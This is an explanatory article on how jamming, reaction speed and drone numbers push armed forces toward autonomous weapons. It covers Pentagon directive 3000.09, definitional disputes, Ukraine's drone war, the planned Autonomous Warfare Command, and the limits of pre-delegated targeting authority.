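# Jamming, machine-speed combat and the military pressure toward autonomous weapons

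## How remotely controlled weapons work and what a cut link changes

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. Some have existed for decades, mostly in air defence. With most armed drones, though, a person flies the aircraft by radio, watches the picture from its camera and decides what to hit. Armed forces that want to hand more of this work to machines give three practical reasons: enemies jam the radio link, attacks come too fast for a person to approve each response, and there are more drones than people to fly them. Each reason concerns a different part of finding and hitting a target.

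### One flight from launch to impact

The first-person-view drone, common in the war in Ukraine, is a small aircraft with several rotors, a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot sits some kilometres behind the front line and wears goggles that show the camera's picture. A control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and a video link carries the picture back. Many models also use satellite navigation, such as GPS, to determine their position.

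At launch the pilot needs control and video, and both signals are strong because the drone is close. On the way out the drone relies largely on satellite navigation, which lets an autopilot hold a course. A pilot who loses it can still steer by roads and tree lines as long as the video lasts. Over the target area video matters most, because the pilot has to find a vehicle and tell a military truck from a civilian one. In the final dive satellite navigation hardly helps because the target may be moving, and the pilot needs video and control at every instant. A link can become useless before it breaks. At 100 kilometres per hour a drone covers about 14 metres in half a second, so video that arrives half a second late can cause a miss. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists narrow bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the problems that robots meet in military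 use.

### Why the link fails near the target

Jamming means transmitting radio noise that drowns out a control, video or navigation signal. A transmitter's power spreads over an ever larger sphere, so the signal weakens with the square of the distance: a receiver twice as far away picks up a quarter of the power. This is the inverse-square law. The receiver for the control link sits on the drone, where the operator's signal and the jammer's noise arrive together. In open air, their ratio is

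noise ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)²

If the jammer and the operator transmit with equal power, and the jammer is beside the target, 8 kilometres from the operator, the weapon receives noise and signal at equal strength halfway to the target. The noise is 9 times stronger than the signal with 2 kilometres to go, 49 times stronger with 1 kilometre to go, and 225 times stronger with 500 metres to go.

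Engineers can build radios that work under noise much stronger than the signal, so the link does not fail at any single ratio. But the square in the formula limits what such radios gain. A radio that copes with noise 9 times stronger than the signal loses the link 2 kilometres from the target. One that copes with noise 225 times stronger, a 25-fold improvement, still loses it 500 metres away. At 100 kilometres per hour, the drone has 72 seconds left to fly in the first case and 18 in the second. These figures are only illustrative, since they ignore terrain and directional antennas. In this simple geometry, better radios shorten the stretch that the drone must fly without its pilot but do not remove it. Most of the evidence on how often that stretch makes a drone miss comes from Ukraine.

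Flying low can cut the link even without a jammer. The radio signals that carry video travel in roughly straight lines. Over perfectly flat ground, the horizon is about 36 kilometres from a drone at 100 metres and about 8 kilometres from one at 5 metres, and hills, trees and buildings block the path much sooner. A pilot who dives at a vehicle behind a wood may therefore lose the picture just by descending. If the drone has a clear view of the target, a jammer there also has a clear path to the drone, so descending weakens the operator's signal but not the jamming.

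Satellite navigation is easier to disrupt than either link. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are so faint at the ground that a low-power transmitter can jam them over a wide area.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a single attack on a target, from the decision to fire to impact. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington think tank, describes it as a sequence of actions, which soldiers call a "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain". Six steps are enough to compare weapons, starting with the search that comes before the decision to fire. A person or machine searches an area, identifies an object (this is a tank), selects it (this tank is the one to attack), approves the attack, guides the weapon and strikes.

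All of this comes late in a military operation, after the decision to start the operation and the targeting process, in which commanders choose what to attack. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, and Lauren Kahn describe these earlier stages in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Some militaries use AI during targeting to recommend targets. This software is not a weapon, and the weapon that attacks a recommended target may have little autonomy or a great deal.

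| Step | Remote control | Terminal guidance | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Approve | Person | Person | No approval of each attack; a person can stop it | No approval of each attack |
| Guide | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
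| Strike | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Under terminal guidance, onboard software steers the weapon over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone in use in Ukraine that can complete an attack by itself after a person selects the target. The usual example of supervised autonomy is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against missiles. Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that when too many missiles approach, an operator can switch on an algorithm that aims and fires at them. Even under full autonomy, people choose when and where to activate the weapon and what type of target it may attack.

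When a remotely controlled weapon loses its link, its operator can no longer control it and the attack usually fails. A drone with terminal guidance continues its attack if the pilot has already marked the target, but the pilot can no longer call it off. If the pilot has not marked a target, the attack usually fails, as it does with any other remotely controlled drone. A weapon under supervised autonomy keeps selecting and firing at targets after its supervisor loses contact, so it becomes fully autonomous unless its designers made it stop when the link is lost. A fully autonomous weapon needs no link.

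People therefore decide before the flight what the machine will do if the link is cut. A drone can land, turn back, hold its last course, carry on to a marked target or search for a new one. The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's policy barred a semi-autonomous weapon (one whose operator picks the targets) on an unmanned craft from attacking anything that an authorised person had not already selected if communications degraded or failed. A jammed drone could still finish its attack under that rule.

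### What counts as autonomous

The most cited definition of autonomous weapons comes from the current version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which sets limits on their design, testing and use. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still track and identify objects, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target.

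Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as an operator selecting a target. In the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A weapon sent against that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text and notes that the core definition has not changed since 2012.

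The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is still hard to apply. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is operating in some area can fire a missile whose seeker switches on in flight, detects a radar and homes in on it. Horowitz classes this missile as semi-autonomous, and so does the directive when tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker finds only the radar the pilot had in mind. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, apply the same definition and class it as autonomous. The pilot's intention supports calling the missile semi-autonomous, while its behaviour after launch supports calling it autonomous.

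Lundgren and Wood call the American wording the "standard" view, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share in substance. They object that it is too broad because it covers missile interceptors and even landmines, although a separate clause excludes mines from the directive's scope. Other definitions are too narrow. The British defence ministry formerly required that an autonomous system be capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. In 2018 China backed a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but defined them by criteria that Hepworth and colleagues call technologically and logically implausible. A government's choice of definition can thus determine whether a ban would restrict it at all.

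On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN convention on conventional weapons, agreed to characterize *lethal* autonomous weapons as weapons and technical components that work together and can identify, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in, causing loss of life. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this leaves open which components count as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts covered only components with a functional tie to the weapon, but under the new text a networked sensor might count just because it could feed data to an attack. Lundgren and Wood object to the clause on loss of life because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground, even though the interceptor was not meant for use against people.

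The ambiguity of the term "autonomous weapon" has had practical effects. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the company meant weapons that would select and engage targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon's category is wider because it includes weapons under supervision. Horowitz and Kahn attribute part of the rupture between the company and the Pentagon to this difference. They propose asking how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous.

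Even with an agreed definition, the facts of a particular attack can remain in doubt. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, had "hunted down" retreating fighters the year before, and that the drones could attack without a data connection to an operator. A drone without a data link may be homing in on a target that a person chose beforehand or choosing its own, and the two can look alike from outside. Inspecting the wreckage might not settle the question either. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that even a weapon's internal parts will not always give a clear picture of what it can do.

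### Lost links, short time and too few operators

Jamming, speed and numbers often appear together as a single case for autonomy, but they strain different steps of an engagement.

A lost link cuts a pilot off from a distant weapon, even though the pilot may have plenty of time and only one drone to fly. Guidance in the last seconds or minutes fails first, and software that takes over only the guidance would cover that gap. The software would have to select the target only if the link failed before the pilot had found one.

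Operators can run short of time even with a perfect link, or when sitting next to the weapon. If a missile flying at 300 metres per second appears on a ship's radar at 15 kilometres, the crew has 50 seconds to detect it, identify it, approve a response and intercept it. If ten missiles arrive together, that leaves 5 seconds for each. This is a saturation attack, one with more drones or missiles than the defender can handle at once, and it strains identification and approval. The 2023 directive makes special provision for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

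Under remote control, 200 drones in the air need 200 pilots, so a force can run short of operators. If software did the flying and searching, and a person needed 30 seconds to check and approve each drone's target, the approvals would take 100 minutes in total. Five people could do that work during a 20-minute flight if the requests came in evenly, though in battle they seldom would. Even so, the force could do without most of its pilots and still have a person approve every attack.

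Jamming, a shortage of pilots and a lack of time to react are separate problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse. If five people approve the attacks of 200 drones, the force needs fewer pilots but becomes more exposed to jamming, because those five need a working link to every drone. Terminal guidance lets a drone cross the last 500 metres despite jamming, but each drone still needs a pilot until then. A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles because the crew has only seconds to react, so its record is poor evidence that a jammed drone should choose its own targets.

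## The case that jamming and speed make autonomy unavoidable

Some officials, officers and weapons makers think that jamming, speed and numbers together leave armed forces no choice. Whatever they would prefer, the argument goes, they will have to field weapons that attack without a person's approval. At its strongest the argument has five steps:

1. Enemies will cut the links between weapons and their operators.
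2. Some threats arrive faster than people can decide what to do about them.
3. A force that needs one operator for each drone cannot match an enemy that attacks in mass.
4. Rivals will field weapons that attack without human approval, whatever anyone else does.
5. A force that insists on human approval of each attack therefore loses.

This version of the argument is a composite. Its proponents tend to argue for one or two of the steps, and they often leave the last step unstated.

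An opponent who answers the argument about jamming must still answer those about speed and numbers. The argument about rivals is different because it depends on what the enemy does. If two armies jam each other and both require human approval, both waste drones and neither gains much from the other's rule, although the army with fewer people suffers more from a shortage of pilots. Requiring approval becomes a serious handicap once the enemy stops requiring it.

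Even then, defeat follows only under three further assumptions. First, software must choose targets well enough to be worth using when a person cannot. Second, no smaller change can be enough, including terminal guidance or pre-delegated authority, meaning permission to attack that a commander gives in advance and limits by target type, place, time or number. Third, the handicap must be large enough to decide a war, since armies often win despite being worse than the enemy at something.

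Evidence can test most of these claims, though not all of them equally well.

| Claim | Is it empirical? | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies will cut the links | Yes | How often attacks fail because of a lost link, and how many of those terminal guidance saves |
| Some threats are too fast for people | Yes | The time between detection and impact, compared with the time a trained crew needs |
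| One operator per drone cannot match mass | Yes | How many drones one person can supervise before errors mount |
| Rivals will field such weapons anyway | Partly, because it is a forecast | What rivals have already fielded, and how states behaved in earlier arms races |
| A force that insists on approval loses | Only indirectly | How much of an advantage autonomy gives in battle, and whether smaller changes give the same |

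### The idea of hyperwar

The argument is at least two decades older than the drone war in Ukraine. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's quarterly, Adams (2001) expected weapons to become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. Weapons have already reached that point in speed and number.

The idea got its popular name, "hyperwar", from John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, then head of the AI company SparkCognition. Their article "On Hyperwar" appeared in 2017 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's invented scenes, in which swarms of weapons fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, and make their decisions in real time without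 people.

The theory behind these scenes is the OODA loop, a standard idea in American military thinking. A fighter observes, orients himself, decides and acts, then repeats the loop. Whoever completes it faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed. At a talk in December 2021, which the Pentagon's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme summarised (SMA (2021)), Allen defined hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through new technologies. According to the summary, the time to complete the loop is increasingly likely to shrink to almost nothing.

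As machines speed up the rest of an attack, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time, which increases the pressure to remove it. If a person takes 20 seconds to approve an attack and the rest of the work, from finding the target to hitting it, takes an hour, the approval adds about half a per cent. If machines cut the rest to 5 seconds, the approval takes up 80 per cent of the total, and a rival who leaves the person out is five times as fast. This matters only when the extra 20 seconds change the outcome, as they can when a missile is approaching a ship but usually don't when the target is a parked truck.

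Allen and Husain claim less than the five-step argument needs. In an essay for the Indian magazine *Force*, they predict that people will make far fewer of the decisions in "the vast majority of processes traditionally required to wage war". Those processes include much more than attacks, so the prediction could come true if a force automated its logistics, sensors and planning while a person still approved each strike. Summarizing their view later in *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) predict that human control over most decisions will shrink to a minimum, and urge the United States to adopt safer and more explainable AI to keep its lead. Allen, a retired general, and Husain, a businessman who sold AI, are making a forecast about war in general, and they don't estimate how much an army loses by keeping people in charge of attacks.

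The term spread through the American armed forces anyway. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article published by Marine Corps University, treats hyperwar as a common term for future fighting in which human decision-making may be almost absent. It also reports unease among officers and scholars, and cites Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision is more than a mathematical computation.

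### Ukraine's drone experts and the Pentagon

People in Ukraine base their case for autonomy on jamming and on what they expect the enemy to do soon, rather than on speed as the hyperwar writers do. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist better known as "Flash", advises Ukraine's defence ministry on drone warfare. He wrote on social media that every kind of strike drone will without doubt rank targets, choose one and decide to attack it autonomously in the near future, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which relayed a report by Business Insider.

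He was thinking mainly of the Shahed, a long-range Iranian drone that Russia builds by the thousand each month under the name Geran and launches in waves of several hundred. Three abilities would make such a drone almost independent of its operators, and Beskrestnov says two of them exist. Chinese-made cameras can already find an object and keep it in view. He says both sides also have terminal guidance, though it is harder to fit to a fixed-wing aircraft like the Shahed than to a small drone with rotors. The third ability is software that picks the target and decides to attack, and he says both armies are at an early stage of testing it in combat.

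Beskrestnov is making a forecast, and as tportal reports it, he does not call on Ukraine to give up human approval. His example also shows that jamming is only part of the reason for autonomy. Most Shaheds follow a route that their crews program before launch, so they can hit a fixed building without a link to an operator. Choosing targets on board would let them attack things that move or that nobody had located at launch, which would be attractive even without jamming.

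Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance software for drones, goes further and claims that nobody can stop the development any more. His claim is the title of his LB.ua interview, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). His employer profits if customers believe him. There is some support for the claim about jamming in LB.ua, where soldiers of the Khartiia brigade said in March that the Bumblebee drone works with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

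As evidence for the claim about rivals, LB.ua cites a Russian Molniya drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. It reports that analysis of the debris showed the drone had used an AI system to choose the target itself. If so, Russia has already fielded such a weapon at least once. UNIDIR's warning that a weapon's parts do not always reveal what it can do applies here too, and one strike does not show how widely Russia uses the technology.

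The Pentagon's leaders argue mostly from numbers and rivalry. In *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memo of 29 June, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them at scale. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that in September he compared expensive weapons to lightning and masses of cheap drones to the wind and rain of a storm. "Today, we need both quality and quantity," he said.

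That is an argument for buying more drones, and it leads to autonomy only if the force cannot find enough people to fly them. Part of Hegseth's remedy in the same speech was to find those people by creating new military occupations and career paths for work with autonomous systems. He did not say how many drones each person would handle.

The Pentagon comes closest to concluding that restraint loses wars in the AI strategy it issued in January (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells his commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He applies this to all military AI, from office software to what the strategy calls "kill chain execution".

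He means the speed of adoption. He wants soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wants monthly figures on how fast projects move. Adams and the hyperwar writers meant the seconds in which a weapon or its crew must react. Proof that the Pentagon buys too slowly would not show that people take too long to make decisions in combat. An army could buy new drones every month and still have a person approve each attack, and navies have had guns that fire by themselves for decades despite slow procurement.

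### When the country's existence is at stake

Besides the prediction that armed forces will give up human approval, there is a moral argument that a country under attack is entitled to do so, and that the ethics of autonomous weapons is a question for countries at peace. On this view, if an invader threatens a state's existence and is willing to use autonomous weapons, those who demand restraint are asking the victim to accept a greater risk of defeat, which they do not share.

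*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026 by UNITED24 Media, an outlet with ties to the Ukrainian government, quotes Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he says, adding that humanitarian law will always clash with this to some extent. Hoskins is predicting what states do. His prediction would justify their conduct only if survival outweighed the rules, and the laws of war do not accept that premise. They bind the defender as well as the aggressor because they protect people who had no part in starting the war, some of whom live in the towns the defender is fighting over.

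Hoskins's second point strengthens the moral argument. He thinks human approval is largely an illusion because operators are always under pressure to go along with the machine. An operator who agrees with it and turns out to be right pleases everyone, but one who disagrees and turns out to be right changes nothing. If approval protects civilians so little, a country that drops it gives up little. How much it protects them depends on how operators behave, which researchers can measure, and the same observation could equally support giving operators more time and better information.

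The moral argument also depends on the five-step argument being sound, because survival can justify dropping human approval only if keeping it endangers survival. People most often make the case on behalf of Ukraine, which had not officially reached that conclusion by August 2026. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules still forbade fully autonomous operation and required a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, although the country had no general policy on autonomous weapons. Practice may have differed from the rules. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that ten drones with no link to an operator killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier, but his account is the only evidence for this.

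### Project Agincourt

American leaders have turned the argument into policy because of competition with rivals, although the United States is not fighting off an invasion. In April 2026 Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would shortly announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, placed under an existing command. Inside Government Contracts (2026) reported this along with the budget request for the 2027 fiscal year, which includes about $74 billion for drones and defences against them. The largest share would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that runs drone programmes. Its budget would rise about 240-fold, from $226 million to $54.6 billion, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026).

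By 30 September the plan had grown, and Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, under a four-star officer. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers over money and equipment. Owen West, who took leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, run Project Agincourt, the year of preparation for the command. They are to bring soldiers, engineers and companies together in short cycles of testing and redesign. Hegseth drew this approach from Ukraine. He said the lesson there is that a force needs a system built to adapt, "not that one type of drone wins wars", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

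The name comes from the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, in which outnumbered English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. Hegseth compares that victory to cheap drones defeating expensive weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) points out that France went on to win the war.

The published aims are about cost and quantity. The approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on stopping a drone than the drone costs. A fleet of cheap drones, each with a human pilot, would satisfy that mission. Neither the mission nor the June memo mentions who approves an attack. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) summarises Army guidance of 1 October that calls for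 "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles) and autonomous combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year. The law firm's summary does not mention human approval either.

The rules on autonomous weapons could still loosen without an announcement. Under the June memo, the office that now leads Agincourt sets the safety standards for drones and decides when they are ready for mass production, so the people whose job is to field drones quickly also judge whether they are safe. The memo does let them halt a system. The Pentagon's policy chief still leads on policy but must coordinate with them on everything involving unmanned systems. The January strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is departmental policy, not statute, but it is unclear from the strategy whether the board could waive parts of it.

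By early December 2026 AutoWarCom had an approved mission and a timetable but no commander. A 30 November memo from West and Strasiser sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations and gives the Pentagon until 7 January to send President Trump its choice of commander. The Senate would have to confirm that person, and by then it will have a Democratic majority. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November and take over the defence committees on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

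Vincent and Greenberg Traurig's lawyers disagree about how much Congress can hold up. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs a statute. The lawyers say that the president can create one himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, and that only the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. The Space Command precedent supports the lawyers' view, and the November memo is consistent with it, since it states that the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if Congress does not act. A bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise a similar command with its own budget line but narrower buying powers. The two chambers were still negotiating the final text in late November.

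Money is the harder obstacle because the start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the bill's passage was in doubt. By the end of November, Republicans expected the $350 billion bill to stall before they lost their majorities, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* (2026).

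## The case for authority given in advance and within limits

A commander can approve an attack before the weapon takes off and set limits on what it may attack. A drone with this pre-delegated authority needs no communication link during its flight. Supporters argue that if the limits are tight enough, a person has already made the decision that matters. An army could then keep human decisions and still fight through jamming, and the claim that restraint loses wars would be wrong.

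Artillery crews already work roughly this way. They fire at a place where someone saw the enemy, and they can't call the shell back if a bus arrives while it is in the air. But the shell falls where the crew aimed it, usually within a minute or two. A drone sent to find targets may search for much longer and then pick one that no person has seen.

Armies also give people limited authority. Under "mission command", which goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a leader states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want armed forces to direct robots similarly. They think that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate, assumes machines that need constant management, and they propose "meaningful human command" instead. They partly concede that the comparison has limits,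 rating several principles of mission command as both applicable and not applicable to machines. A lieutenant who finds a field hospital where the orders mention a gun battery knows that the orders no longer fit, but a drone can detect the mismatch only if its designers foresaw it.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who worked on successive versions of the Pentagon's policy, come close to this position. Their 2015 primer on human control sets three conditions, all of which a commander can meet before launch. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful; and they must have proper training and a weapon designed and tested for effective control.

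### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* recounts. Horowitz told reporters that the 2023 update was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. The central rule of the current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule concerns the use of force, a person can exercise that judgement before launch.

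The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time frame and an area that match what its commander and operator intend, and within any other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone that cannot stay within these limits must break off, because it cannot get that input.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they go into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials check that the design keeps attacks within limits and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. By the second review, testers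 must also have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and someone must be ready to monitor it in use. A substantial change to the software, mission, surroundings or set of targets requires a new review.

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks
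- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so a gun that fires at approaching soldiers does not qualify. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the weapon must still be tested and its attacks kept within limits. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, would require notice of such waivers under federal law.

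The 2023 text omits the 2012 rule on lost links, which kept semi-autonomous drones from attacking anything an operator had not already selected. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode intended to let it act as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails has such a mode, so the Pentagon can build it only after the review or with a waiver.

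### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it bans no type of autonomous weapon. It sets no maximum area, duration or number of attacks. It does not forbid weapons that select people as targets, though these need the senior review.

The US directive on autonomous weapons does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association criticised the 2023 revision for again leaving the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it a missed chance to clear up the ambiguity. CNAS (2023), in its annotated reading, noted that the phrase had been a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations, and that changing it would have been very significant. American diplomats defended the vagueness in a 2018 paper for the UN talks, arguing that the right level of judgement differs between weapons,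 situations and even functions of a single weapon.

A gun that defends a ship and a drone that searches a town for hours need different rules. But a commander who gives a drone 20 minutes in an empty field and one who gives it a day over a city can both claim to have exercised appropriate judgement. The directive leaves reviewers to distinguish between such cases, and outsiders cannot tell from the text what standards they apply.

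The rules also bind only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that they do not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or to police and border forces.

### The revision that the White House ordered

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how the order put a fairly obscure policy at the centre of an argument about military AI. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report that the Russian-language outlet RTVI relayed. The November timetable that Vincent reports for the Autonomous Warfare Command sets no deadline for the directive.

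Trump's memorandum could push the revision either way. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which could mean a shorter senior review. It also requires that the AI they adopt be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone while jamming cuts it off. A strict reading would therefore rule out AI-guided weapons that go on choosing targets without a link, however tight the limits set before launch. A looser reading would count those limits as control. Whoever revises the directive would have to choose between the two readings.

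*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon itself, even if a separate drone or missile carries out the strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update to the Pentagon's existing definitions. Congress may also act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved its own rules.

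### One order for a jammed area

A hypothetical order shows what limits can do. A commander wants to attack enemy howitzers, large guns on tracked vehicles, in an area where jamming will cut every communications link. Scouts have seen three of them. She sends six drones, each able to strike once, with orders to attack only tracked howitzers, only inside a 3 by 2 kilometre box, only between 14:10 and 14:35, and no more than four times in all. A drone that loses track of its position must not attack.

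| Limit | What it rules out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Target type: tracked howitzers | Attacks on cars, houses and people on foot, if the software identifies objects correctly | A harvester that the software takes for a howitzer, a crew that is surrendering, or civilians beside a real howitzer |
| Area: 3 by 2 kilometres | Attacks on the village outside the box | Civilians who enter the box, or a drone with a wrong estimate of its position |
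| Duration: 25 minutes | Attacks after 14:35, when friendly troops will arrive | Anything that changes before 14:35 |
| Number: four attacks | A fifth attack, if the drones can keep a common count | A wrong target in any of the four |

The limit on numbers fails first, because jammed drones cannot exchange signals and so cannot count each other's attacks. The commander can enforce a total of four attacks only by sending four drones.

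The limit on area depends on navigation, which jamming also disrupts. If a drone's estimate of its position can be wrong by 300 metres, the commander must move each side of the box inward by 300 metres to be sure that the drone stays within the original area. That leaves 2.4 by 1.4 kilometres, a little over half the area. Even if the drone never leaves the box, other people can enter it. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour can be 25 kilometres away at 14:10 and inside the box by 14:35.

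Target type is the hardest limit to enforce because it depends on the software recognising what the camera shows. Suppose the box holds the three howitzers and twelve other large vehicles, such as tractors and lorries. The software recognises 90 per cent of howitzers and mistakes one other vehicle in 50 for a howitzer. If the drones examine everything, they will mark on average 2.7 howitzers and 0.24 other vehicles, so about one marked target in twelve is wrong. If the howitzers drove off before the drones arrived, every target the drones mark is wrong, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that they mark at least one, assuming the errors are independent. The order and the software are the same, but the commander's information has gone out of date, which becomes more likely the longer a weapon has been in the air.

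Under the directive, this order makes the drones autonomous weapons, because "any tracked howitzer in the box" is a type of target. If she instead sends the same drones, running the same software, against the particular battery her scouts saw, they could count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review, provided they are unlikely to find anything else. The narrower order is safer because a person has seen the targets, but it fails if the battery moves, which is when an army would most want a drone that can search.

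Time limits are also easier to test than limits on the type of target. Engineers can check that a drone stops attacking at 14:35, but they cannot test its camera on every vehicle, camouflage net and patch of fog it might meet. The problem grows if the software keeps learning in service. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* argues that an enemy can feed such software misleading data and that the tests that cleared it may no longer apply. A time limit or boundary would still work if the learning software could not alter it.

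### Mines, torpedoes and nuclear weapons

Governments set limits on unattended weapons long before computers. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both navies laid mines, many of which drifted loose and went on sinking civilian ships after the war. The Hague Convention of 1907 on contact mines then limited when and where such weapons could remain dangerous. It banned unanchored mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them, anchored mines that stayed dangerous after breaking loose, and torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target.

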